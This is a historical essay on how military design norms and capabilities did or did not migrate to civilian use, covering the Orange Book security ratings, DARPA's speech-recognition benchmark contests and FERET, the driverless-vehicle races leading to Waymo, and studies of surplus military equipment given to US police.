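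An airlift planner with a Secret clearance, for example, can read a Secret mission plan and an unclassified cargo schedule, but the first rule stops her from reading a Top Secret war plan. The second rule stops any program she runs from reading the mission plan and writing to the cargo schedule at the same time.

The second rule is needed because a cleared planner can't be sure what her software does, even if the army trusts her not to copy secrets into public documents. An enemy could give her a useful program, such as one that tidies up documents, with hidden instructions to copy whatever she opens into an unclassified file. Security specialists call this a Trojan horse. The second rule blocks this copying, so nobody has to inspect every program for hidden instructions.

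Engineers found that real systems needed exceptions. A program that manages a shared printer has to read Top Secret documents and send unclassified ones to another queue, which breaks the second rule. Designers had to exempt such programs and show separately that each one was trustworthy.

Information could also leak without breaking either rule. Most systems stop one user from changing a file while another is reading it. A Trojan horse with access to secrets could open and close an unclassified file in a pattern, and an accomplice could decode the pattern by noting when the system refused his attempts to change the file. Designers could slow such leaks but found it impractical to eliminate them all.

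### The classes of the Orange Book

In the late 1970s the Pentagon decided to publish security criteria and have a government centre evaluate commercial products against them, instead of paying contractors to build secure systems. The centre opened in 1981 inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency. It published its criteria, which became known as the Orange Book, on 15 August 1983, and the Pentagon adopted them as a standard in December 1985, according to *The Rainbow Books*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists.

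Each class includes the requirements of the one below it. The right-hand column totals Lipner's yearly counts of completed evaluations, which include some repeat evaluations for new versions of the same product.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal or no protection | – |
| C1 | Users can control who may access their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also keeps audit records and clears old data from storage before reusing it | 32 |
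| B1 | Files carry classification labels, and the system enforces the military rules whatever users want | 28 |
| B2 | The security rules follow a clearly defined formal model | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument shows that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A mathematical proof, made with approved software, shows that the design fits the model | 4 |

The sharpest division is between C2 and B1. In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who else may see it. From B1 upwards, the system blocks any sharing that would break the rules on classified information, even if the owner allows it. The centre's staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" because they expected companies to start there and soon move up.

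Drafts of the criteria included a stricter class, A2, which would have required a proof about the program itself. A1 required a proof only about the design, so programmers could still make mistakes turning it into code. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had created one of the leading programs for automated proof, called it a travesty to certify software on this basis. Peter Neumann, who had led an earlier attempt to build a provably secure system, disagreed. He thought proofs about code were worthless if the design was wrong, and that looking for flaws in the design would bring the biggest benefit soonest.

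The centre dropped A2 because verifying code was so slow. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that fewer than 200 such specialists existed. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel, the small core that enforces the security rules. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly 7 to 20 years to verify the kernel's code.

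### Why businesses wanted something else

The centre expected commercial customers to value the mandatory controls too. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney explained why customers might not. In *A Comparison of Military and Commercial Data Security Policy*, they argued that a business cares less about keeping its data secret (confidentiality) than about preventing improper changes to it (integrity).

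Clark and Wilson pointed out that a company's main defences against fraud are much older than computers. Staff may change the accounts only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent, such as entering each payment in two places that must balance. The company also divides each transaction between several people, so that a thief would need accomplices. For example, one employee orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third approves the payment. Clark and Wilson proposed that computers enforce both practices. A system would let users alter important data only through certified programs and would control which person may run which program on which data.

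The Bell–LaPadula rules do not prevent this kind of fraud. A payroll clerk who raises her own salary has not read anything above her clearance or leaked anything. The rules even let someone with a low clearance write to a more highly classified file he cannot read, so he could damage records without seeing them. Armies care about integrity too, and MITRE had modelled it in the early 1970s, but integrity never received as much attention as secrecy.

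Clark and Wilson's argument led specialists to meet within months, in October 1987, as recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The centre responsible for the Orange Book was among the sponsors, so the people promoting the military definition knew of the objection early.

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, added a case from finance. An analyst may study any bank, but after seeing one bank's confidential files she may not open those of its competitors. Her permissions depend on what she has already read, whereas a military clearance is assigned in advance. They described the commercial policies of the time as "quite alien" to the military thinking in security products.

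### How few top-rated products anyone built or sold

Of the 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, only 15 were at B2 or above, including four at A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When the company planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3. Honeywell settled for B3 and did no further proofs. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

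Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) came closest to offering an A1 system for a widely used commercial computer. It conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype by 1984 and began full trials with customers in late 1989. By then the hardware was nearly obsolete, the system could not connect to Ethernet, and many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations. US export controls would also have hindered sales, even to close allies. DEC cancelled the project in 1990.

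Lipner was the DEC manager who made that decision, so he has a personal stake in the view that the market was too small. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers, but Honeywell's figures and the shortage of other products support his view.

Evaluation added to the delay. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, spent five years in detailed evaluation before it received an A1 rating in 1991. By the time a highly rated product reached the market, it was expensive and out of date compared with ordinary products. Few customers bought it, which kept the price high. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, notes that the Orange Book's classes were written for standalone computers, just before networks became common.

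Even the armed forces bought few such systems. Military buyers often asked for strong security, then waived the requirement when cheaper and more modern products were available. In one Navy experiment with secure electronic messages, the Bell–LaPadula rules made the system almost unusable. The design therefore failed to spread partly because its requirements were too burdensome for many of the people they were meant for, and not only because banks differ from armies.

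### What civilians did adopt

Civilians adopted more from the lower security classes. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, and most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level. C2-style login controls, audit records and file permissions are now common in commercial software. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway, so C2 may not pass the last part of the test for migration. A C2 rating could also mean little in practice. In 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT rating applied only to computers that had no network connection and whose floppy drive was disabled.

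Governments also copied the practice of evaluating commercial products. Several US allies wrote their own versions of the Orange Book, and these merged into an international scheme called the Common Criteria. By 2015, 17 countries were carrying out evaluations under it. This design norm outlived the product it was meant to promote, but its benefits are doubtful. In the late 1990s, researchers who looked for security flaws found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014, the American part of the scheme gave up broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit did not justify the cost.

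Mandatory controls later reached the public in another form. In 2000 the NSA released SELinux, a set of such controls for the Linux operating system, as free software. Google has enforced it throughout Android since 2014, so billions of phones have used it. Android uses it mainly to stop a malicious or faulty app from interfering with the rest of the phone. The owner needs no clearance and sees no classification labels. Phone makers accepted a military mechanism once someone had adapted it to a problem they had.

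### Cheaper proofs in 2026

Mathematical proofs about software had long been too expensive for almost everyone (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026), but AI has now greatly reduced their cost. In a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic used its language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). These proofs cover compiled code, which is what a processor runs, whereas the abandoned class A2 would have covered only the source code that programmers write.

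The proofs establish something narrower than the Orange Book's goal. As EconoTimes explains in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that programs run from 239 specified starting points will finish without a crash or memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. A program could meet that standard and still show a secret file to someone without a clearance. To rule that out, someone has to specify precisely who may see which information.

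Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but Neumann made much the same point about design in the 1980s. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

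Cost is therefore a much weaker objection to something like A1 or A2 than it was in 1985. Demand may be growing as well. Anthropic's researchers argue that the usual defences no longer suffice because AI can easily find and exploit bugs. In 1967 an NSA specialist, Bernard Peters, told a computing conference that a secure system must treat its users' programs as hostile. Few businesses had reason to think that way then, but any company with software on the internet does now. Companies are still unlikely to want the military's hierarchy of clearances, though, and cheaper proofs don't make it any more useful to a bank.

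### Subsidy, timing and shared need

The US government paid to develop the light-water reactor, paid for much of the first civilian plant, and helped foreign buyers with loans and fuel. For secure computers, it funded research and prototypes, but companies had to pay to turn the prototypes into commercial products and get them through evaluation. The government offered these companies mainly the prospect of sales, but its own agencies bought little.

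The reactor was also ready before a civilian market existed, so it had no established product to displace. The Orange Book appeared when companies already had computers they were used to, and the industry was changing faster than the evaluators could work. DEC's system took about nine years from conception to customer trials. A delay that long would have mattered much less to a utility, because a power station can operate for decades.

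Utilities and submariners both needed a dependable source of steam, and utilities could accept a compact reactor even if they didn't need it to be compact. Banks wanted secure computers, as armies did, but they meant something different by security.

Subsidy, timing and shared need all favoured the reactor, so comparing the two programmes cannot show which mattered most. Comparing the Orange Book's C2 and A1 ratings is more informative, because both appeared at the same time and vendors had to pay for most of the work on each. Businesses could use the C2 features and vendors made them standard, while A1 systems remained rare. This suggests that shared need can matter a great deal even without much subsidy, though C2 was also far cheaper to meet and government buyers insisted on it more consistently.

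## Pentagon research contests, from speech recognition to driverless taxis

Civilian AI got a design norm from the Pentagon's speech-recognition contests and a capability from its driverless-vehicle races. In the mid-1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US armed forces, began to make speech-recognition teams compete for the best score on the same data. This was a much faster way to test research than the Orange Book evaluations, which took years for each product, and most machine-learning researchers now work this way. In the 2000s DARPA also ran races for driverless vehicles, and some of the leading entrants went on to build driverless taxis.

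### Why DARPA started keeping score

DARPA had long funded AI by picking eminent people and leaving them alone. Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history based partly on 45 interviews, describes grants of two to three million dollars a year to leading researchers at three universities, with few conditions. The researchers knew so little about military needs that DARPA's staff wrote the military justifications for their proposals. Programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to judge the results, so they watched for signs such as a speaker's nervousness and the reactions of other grantees.

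Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, likened its appeal for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. DARPA funded some speech research until the mid-1970s and then stopped for about ten years, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022).

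Accounts differ on who thought of the remedy. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager who had only a small budget in 1985, and say that his colleague Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the NSA, organised the first contest in 1987. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Wayne with the idea and calls it "glamour-and-deceit-proof". An abstract for an AAAS (2011) conference talk likewise describes the method as originally an attempt to guard against fraud. The scores also let programme managers show their superiors a persuasive graph of falling error rates.

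### The common task method, step by step

DARPA called its approach the common task method. A typical cycle went like this:

1. The sponsor chooses a narrow task, such as transcribing sentences that people read aloud from a limited vocabulary.
2. It pays for a shared set of recordings and for correct transcripts of them.
3. Every team receives part of the data to train its system on. The organisers hold back the rest as a test.
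4. Each team builds its system however it likes and runs it on the test recordings.
5. A neutral body, often the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, scores the results by a formula fixed in advance.
6. The teams meet, explain what they changed and how much it helped, and copy one another's best ideas. The sponsor then sets a harder task.

The usual score for speech recognition was the word error rate, which compares the system's output with a correct transcript. The rate is (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *S* is the number of wrong words (substitutions), *D* the number of missing words (deletions), *I* the number of extra words (insertions) and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "the ship will leave port at noon" and the system prints "the ship leave sport at noon now", it has dropped "will", replaced "port" and added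 "now", so its error rate is 3/7, or 43 percent. The formula gives all three mistakes equal weight, although only replacing "port" loses the ship's location.

This crude measure settled an argument that had gone on for years. The first test took place in March 1987, according to Linguistic Data Consortium notes. Koch and Peterson report that Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules that year, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Theoretically minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's system won narrowly. In 1988 DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively.

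Larger datasets, faster computers and many years of steady DARPA funding also helped, according to a summary in Interactive AI Magazine of a history by Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman.

### How the method spread

The method reached people without defence contracts through the data. DARPA funded TIMIT, a collection of about five hours of speech first released on CD-ROM in December 1988, already divided into training and test portions. According to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), 630 people each read ten sentences for it. About 70 percent of them were men, 92 percent were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments, which helped to make the recordings. Early speech recognisers worked less well for some groups than for others, which Hardt and Recht find unsurprising given such data. The skew seems to reflect convenience more than any military purpose,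 but civilian researchers inherited it with the recordings.

In 1992 DARPA paid to set up the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, on condition that it later support itself from fees. Companies and universities pay for a year's membership and receive the datasets released that year. The consortium's catalogue has grown to more than 900 datasets, many of them from defence and intelligence programmes.

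Researchers' habits changed too. Hardt and Recht quote Church's observation that researchers who had objected to two tests a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour". Contests spread to information retrieval and computer vision, and academic conferences began to host them without DARPA or NIST. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho described three parts of the method: public training data, a group of competitors, and a referee with hidden test data. He thought this method explained much of machine learning's success.

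The best-known civilian case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that academics assembled from the web. A yearly contest based on it ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin, and most of the field soon turned to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

Koch and Peterson think the field lost variety in achieving this success. They estimated publication rates from 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 and found that work on deep learning grew rapidly after 2012 while work on rival methods stagnated. If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. Tables that showed only accuracy replaced graphs that showed how much data a method needed. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which makes a similar argument, adds that deep learning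 entrenched benchmarks, because it is hard to judge an opaque system any other way. By then large technology companies had overtaken the government as the main outside influence on the field, so DARPA is only partly responsible for the result.

### FERET and face recognition

The Face Recognition Technology (FERET) programme shows in more detail what a defence sponsor can pass on through a contest. According to NIST, it started in September 1993 with Jonathon Phillips of the Army Research Laboratory as technical agent. The first year was meant to establish whether automatic face recognition was viable and to set a baseline for measuring progress. After the second phase, the Pentagon's office for counterdrug technology began demonstrating the results.

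When work on the FERET face recognition benchmark began, researchers had too few photographs to compare their methods. The Pentagon and NIST spent $6.5 million on it, according to *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of 133 face datasets. Photographers held 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, using the same set-up each time. The first version had 2,413 images of 856 people. The collection grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people, and researchers could request the images.

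By October 1998, FERET was the de facto standard for evaluating face recognition, according to *The FERET Verification Testing Protocol for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Rizvi, Phillips and Moon, 1998). Phillips had moved to NIST by then, and that year the agency also published *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998), written by researchers from both NIST and the Army laboratory. The method therefore reached a civilian agency partly through a person, the route Branscomb considered most important. FERET is also the most cited dataset in Raji and Fried's survey, with 8,126 citations, although it has had more time to collect them than later datasets.

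Companies soon had products to test. *The Design and Implementation of the Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000* explains that government agencies kept asking the counterdrug office how well these products worked, so the office organised a new evaluation with DARPA and the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm. The test began with 13,872 images of about 1,462 people. By 2013, NIST was running it on 30.2 million images of 14.4 million people.

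Raji and Fried found that sponsors' aims shaped what the tests measured. The Department of Homeland Security funded one version of the vendor test that used photographs from Mexican applicants for US visas. For decades the main tasks were identifying suspects, controlling access and watching crowds. Uses such as unlocking a phone or measuring an audience's attention became prominent only after 2014, when deep learning had made the technology much more accurate.

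They also argue that this history shaped the metrics. That is harder to show, because anyone designing a phone lock would also need the two standard measures: the false match rate, which is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate, which is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects.

The more serious problem is that people infer too much from a good score. Suppose a camera checks 10,000 passers-by against a watchlist that includes five of them, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It will raise about ten false alarms. If it also spots four of the five wanted people, about ten of its 14 alerts will be wrong, even though it cleared 99.9 percent of the innocent. Raji and Fried cite eight police trials in London between 2016 and 2018 in which 96 percent of the identifications were false,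 while academic papers were reporting nearly perfect results.

Seeking consent was a norm in the government-funded tests, but it did not last in civilian research. The organisers of the vendor test of 2000 used unpaid volunteers who had been briefed and had agreed to take part, and the early photo sessions generally paid attention to consent. In 2007 academics released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of more than 13,000 photographs from the web. Many similar datasets followed, some of them gathered without asking anyone's permission. Government agencies were not consistently better, since they also used mugshots and visa photographs. Researchers kept the contest and the score but dropped the consent safeguard for reasons that did not depend on military influence. They wanted more varied images and, later, enough of them for deep learning.

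### Would science have produced benchmarks anyway?

There is a good case that it would. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs, a civilian company, scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers to compare methods of character recognition. Highleyman mailed the data on punch cards to other researchers. One of them, Woody Bledsoe at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, trained his system on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first time anyone split a dataset into training and test data. A few years later Bledsoe attempted face recognition with money from an unnamed intelligence agency.

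Highleyman's benchmark did not catch on. Hardt and Recht think that fewer than 20 copies may have existed. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, benchmarks "hibernated throughout the 1970s". They returned in the late 1980s. DARPA held its first speech contest in 1987. That same year, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a doctoral student named David Aha put a collection of datasets online at the University of California, Irvine. He wanted to compare his algorithms with a rival's and thought it ridiculous that nobody had provided such a service. Researchers adopted it quickly, and by 1995 some were complaining that it encouraged dull papers about tiny improvements.

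Aha's repository is strong evidence that shared datasets would have spread without DARPA. But DARPA introduced the referee, the secret test, the rule that competitors must explain their methods, and the risk of losing a grant for scoring badly, all of which the repository lacked. Church argues that no other kind of speech and language programme could have won funding in America at the time, which suggests that without the contests there would have been much less speech research to benchmark.

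By the four-part test, the common task method is a partial case of migration. Civilians had benchmarks before DARPA did, but DARPA turned them into an organised contest, and people, money and datasets carried that version into civilian research. It was also a research funder's norm rather than a soldier's, since it came from a manager's need to know whether scientists were exaggerating. Any civilian funder could have had the same problem.

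The norm of benchmarking has since begun to spread from civilian AI back to the military. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to use benchmarks much more widely when it tests the AI it buys.

### Three races for driverless vehicles

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles be able to operate without a crew by 2015. DARPA offered prizes to attract people other than its usual contractors. As in the speech contests, every team had the same task and the same measure of success, but this time a team had to finish the course to win anything.

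| Contest | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | None of the 15 finalists finished; Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went furthest, at just over 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 5 of 23 finalists finished; Stanford's car won in just under 7 hours |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a disused air base, among other traffic | 6 of 11 finalists finished; Carnegie Mellon came first and Stanford second |

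Stanford's 2005 car, Stanley, shows how fast the technology improved. Its lasers measured the ground ahead accurately, but only over a short distance, which limited its speed. A camera had a much longer range, but its images alone did not show which ground was safe. The software learned what the ground that the lasers had found to be flat looked like in the camera image, then searched for similar ground further away. It did this continuously as the terrain changed, so the car could drive faster on open stretches.

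The 2007 race required different skills. Vehicles had to obey California's traffic rules, take turns at junctions, park, and avoid human drivers and one another. Five of the six finishers carried a new spinning laser scanner that covered every direction. Its inventor, David Hall of Velodyne, had entered the earlier races. Similar scanners later became standard on driverless test cars.

### From the races to the taxi

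Driverless cars are one of the clearest cases of military AI moving into civilian use. Google began a secret driverless-car project in January 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's contest team. He hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, and several of Stanford's engineers, including Mike Montemerlo and Dmitri Dolgov. The project became the company Waymo in 2016, and Dolgov later became its co-chief executive.

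In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars, which had no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020. The lags from the 2007 race, which was the closest to ordinary driving, are therefore:

- 1 year and 2 months until Google's project began
- 7 years and 11 months until Mahan's ride
- 12 years and 11 months until a public service

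The driverless taxi service opened to the public 16 years and 7 months after the failed race of 2004. People from the races moved into civilian work in less time than the average first civilian patent citation, which took three to four years. Nearly all of the delay came afterwards, while engineers turned a car that could complete a course into one that could drive in a city every day.

Civilians might have developed driverless taxis without DARPA. In the 1980s and 1990s Ernst Dickmanns, a professor in Munich, developed self-driving cars with Daimler in a European civilian programme. In 1995 one of them drove from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly by itself. His university trained officers for the German armed forces, so his work was not wholly civilian either. But carmakers did not turn it into a driverless service, and Google's project relied on people who had learned to build whole vehicles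 for DARPA's races. DARPA probably brought the driverless taxi forward by some years, but the number is unknown.

"Spin-off" is also an odd word for this, because the armed forces never had the capability themselves. University teams developed it, companies turned it into a product, and the Army missed its 2015 goal by a wide margin.

### Where the safety rules came from

An army could reasonably accept a driverless truck that crashes more often than one driven by a human if it keeps soldiers away from roadside bombs. A taxi company could not justify the extra crashes this way, because its passengers could take an ordinary taxi. DARPA did not make this trade-off in its own races. The vehicles carried nobody, and DARPA required a radio-controlled emergency stop.

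The rules for driverless taxis came from civilian law. California began requiring permits for tests with a safety driver in 2014 and created permits for cars without one in 2018. The state's motor vehicle department decides whether a car may drive on public roads, and its utilities commission decides whether the car may carry paying passengers. Companies must hold $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover and report every collision within ten days. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered companies across the country to report crashes involving automated driving. The agency's authority comes from a 1966 law on the safety of ordinary cars.

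Companies also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo published its approach to them in 2023. Safety cases are the most likely place to find a military contribution, because defence engineers used them earlier, as did the nuclear and oil industries. However, the method does not determine how much risk to accept.

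Civilian regulators and companies were sometimes willing to take risks. Arizona required much less of companies than California did, which helped make it a popular place to test driverless cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. Federal investigators also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. Commercial competition can explain such choices without any Pentagon influence.

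The case of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, shows that regulators tolerated little harm. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and admitted in a criminal case to filing a false one. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

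### What the crash record shows

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, examined 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They compared the cars with human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same cities (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin), leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drove most. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than these drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. In Waymo's update to June 2025, which covered 96 million miles, the reduction in the most serious crashes was 91 percent.

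Waymo chose the method, but its crash counts come from reports that it must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check them. A stronger objection is that the average human driver is easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or driving old cars. A passenger's alternative may be a sober professional in a new car. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed part of this objection by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent cars that have features such as automatic braking. Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims. The evidence about deaths is much weaker, because Americans suffer only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and even no deaths over 96 million miles would prove little.

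Regulators have not treated a low average crash rate as sufficient. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, though none of these incidents injured a child.

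## Military equipment in police departments

The US armed forces have been passing surplus equipment to the police since 1990. A police force can use a surplus army truck almost as it is, whereas driverless cars needed more than a decade of civilian engineering after DARPA's races. Some researchers argue that the equipment also changes how officers behave, so the transfers carry norms as well as capabilities. Others have used the transfer records to test this.

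### What the Pentagon gives, and on what terms

Congress first authorised the transfers in its defence law for 1990 and 1991, and made them permanent in section 1033 of the law for 1997, which gave the 1033 programme its name. According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO Public Information*, more than 8,800 law enforcement agencies have enrolled, and the Pentagon has transferred equipment worth $8.4 billion. That figure uses the prices the armed forces originally paid, often decades earlier, so the equipment was worth much less when the police got it.

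A police department that wants surplus military equipment chooses it from an online list and sends a written justification to a coordinator appointed by the state's governor. If the coordinator approves, the Defense Logistics Agency, which disposes of the surplus, also reviews the request. The equipment is free, but the department pays for shipping, storage and maintenance.

According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs*, police departments become the owners of ordinary goods such as office furniture, first aid kits and sleeping bags. The Pentagon only lends them "controlled" items, which include rifles, night-vision equipment and demilitarised vehicles, and can take these back. To borrow them, a department needs the consent of its city council or another local authority, published rules for their use, and yearly training. In 2019, 92 percent of the property issued was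 ordinary goods. That figure is probably a share of items, in which case it understates the importance of vehicles, which cost far more than sleeping bags.

The agency removes specifically military technology, such as communication equipment, from vehicles and aircraft before handing them over. It does not supply tanks, armed drones, uniforms, helmets or body armour. Police who wear military-style helmets have therefore bought them commercially or got them through another federal programme, so the 1033 records cover only some of the equipment that makes a police force look like an army.

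Police forces had to put the equipment to use within a year of receiving it, according to a 2014 White House review cited in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier* (Bove and Gavrilova, 2017). This requirement may have encouraged them to use it more.

### Equipment and killings by police

Casey Delehanty, Jack Mewhirter, Ryan Welch and Jason Wilks published the best-known evidence that military equipment makes police more violent. Welch and Mewhirter describe it in The Monkey Cage's *Does military equipment lead police officers to be more violent* (2017). The team used the criminologist Peter Kraska's definition of militarisation, which has material, cultural, organisational and operational parts. They hypothesised that an increase in the material part raises the other three, so officers who receive military equipment would start to use military language, form elite units and enter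 risky situations more readily.

"Militarization and Police Violence: The Case of the 1033 Program" (2017) compared military equipment transfers with killings by police in every county of Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire, the states whose data on such deaths were ready when the study began. It controlled for income, population, violent crime and drug use. In its model, a county that went from no equipment to about $2.5 million worth, the most any one agency in the data received, would have more than twice as many killings the following year.

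That comparison uses the two extremes of the data, and few counties are near the upper one. The four states also have only about 50 counties between them. Selection is a more basic problem, because police forces choose whether to request equipment, and those that do may already differ from those that don't. A sheriff who faces more armed criminals or likes aggressive tactics might request rifles and also have officers who kill more people, without the rifles causing the additional deaths.

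The researchers tried to rule out other explanations by looking at how often police shot dogs. They reasoned that if dangerous criminals explained both the equipment and the killings, police with more equipment would have no reason to shoot more pets. These police did shoot more pets, which is decent evidence against that explanation. It is much weaker evidence against the explanation based on aggressive sheriffs, because police often shoot dogs during home raids, and a force that already favored raids might well want military equipment for them.

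### Two studies that found benefits

Bove and Gavrilova used changes in American military spending to deal with selection, much as Draca did in his study of defence contractors. When the Pentagon spends heavily, for instance on the war in Afghanistan, it later has more surplus equipment to give away, so counties that regularly take part in the programme receive more for reasons unrelated to local crime. They compared regular and occasional recipients after years of high and low military spending.

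One study examined more than 176,000 transfers of military equipment to police departments between 2006 and 2012. By the researchers' most conservative estimate, 10 percent more equipment led to 5.9 fewer crimes per 100,000 people the following year, or 0.24 percent of the average. The extra equipment was worth about $5,800 per county, and they valued the prevented crimes at roughly $112,000. They found essentially no effect on arrests, which suggested to them that the equipment deterred criminals instead of helping police catch them. They also found no effect on injuries to officers or on the number of offenders killed.

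A return of almost 20 to 1 on second-hand goods is somewhat suspicious. The data also cover only seven years, so they include few rises and falls in the Pentagon's budget, and some other national trend could have affected regular recipients differently from others. The result still held when Bove and Gavrilova allowed each county its own trend in crime.

In *Peacekeeping Force* (2017), Harris, Park and colleagues focused on tactical weapons, optics and vehicles, and collected records of citizens' complaints by hand. To deal with selection, they used changes in the equipment's availability and the cost of acquiring it. More equipment led to fewer complaints, fewer assaults on officers and more drug arrests, with no increase in offenders' deaths. In a university press release, *Study finds tactical gear does not cause police to be more aggressive* (2017), Harris stressed that they had studied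 one factor among many, and that better relations with the public depended more on people than on equipment.

The Justice Department used both papers in a background brief for President Trump's plan to lift restrictions on the programme, according to the American Economic Association's *Reconsidering Police Militarization* (2017). Trump lifted the restrictions on 28 August 2017, the same month the papers came out.

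### Faulty records

In December 2020 two studies in the same journal issue undermined these results. The first, by Anna Gunderson and colleagues, showed that adding up equipment by county can mislead. Suppose crime falls in a city while a suburban force in the same county receives several armoured vehicles. County totals would make it look as if the vehicles reduced crime, although the city's police never had them. When Gunderson's team repeated the analysis with records for each police force, they found no convincing sign that the equipment reduced crime. Emory University's announcement of the study, *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020), attributes the earlier findings to unreliable data.

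Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, found a problem with the inventories. Each lists what police held at one moment, but earlier researchers had used a single inventory to reconstruct many years. If a department received ten rifles in 2008 and returned them in 2013, a 2014 inventory would suggest that the department had never had them. Lowande tracked individual items through 22 versions of the inventory. *Re-evaluating police militarization*, Mummolo's commentary on the two studies, reports that about one in five weapons had been returned or destroyed within five years. These losses were related to policing outcomes, so they would bias the results, not just make them less precise.

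The University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* reports that the same data problems affect studies linking equipment to police violence. Correcting for selection does not help if the equipment figures are wrong. Masera (2016), in *Bringing War Home*, for example, used each police force's distance from the Pentagon's storage centres, since forces pay for transport, but this method still needs an accurate count of what each force had.

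Lowande avoided the problem by studying President Obama's 2015 order that police return certain equipment. Some places kept theirs for arbitrary reasons probably unrelated to crime. Lowande found no discernible difference in crime, officer deaths, or assaults on officers between places that lost equipment and places that kept it.

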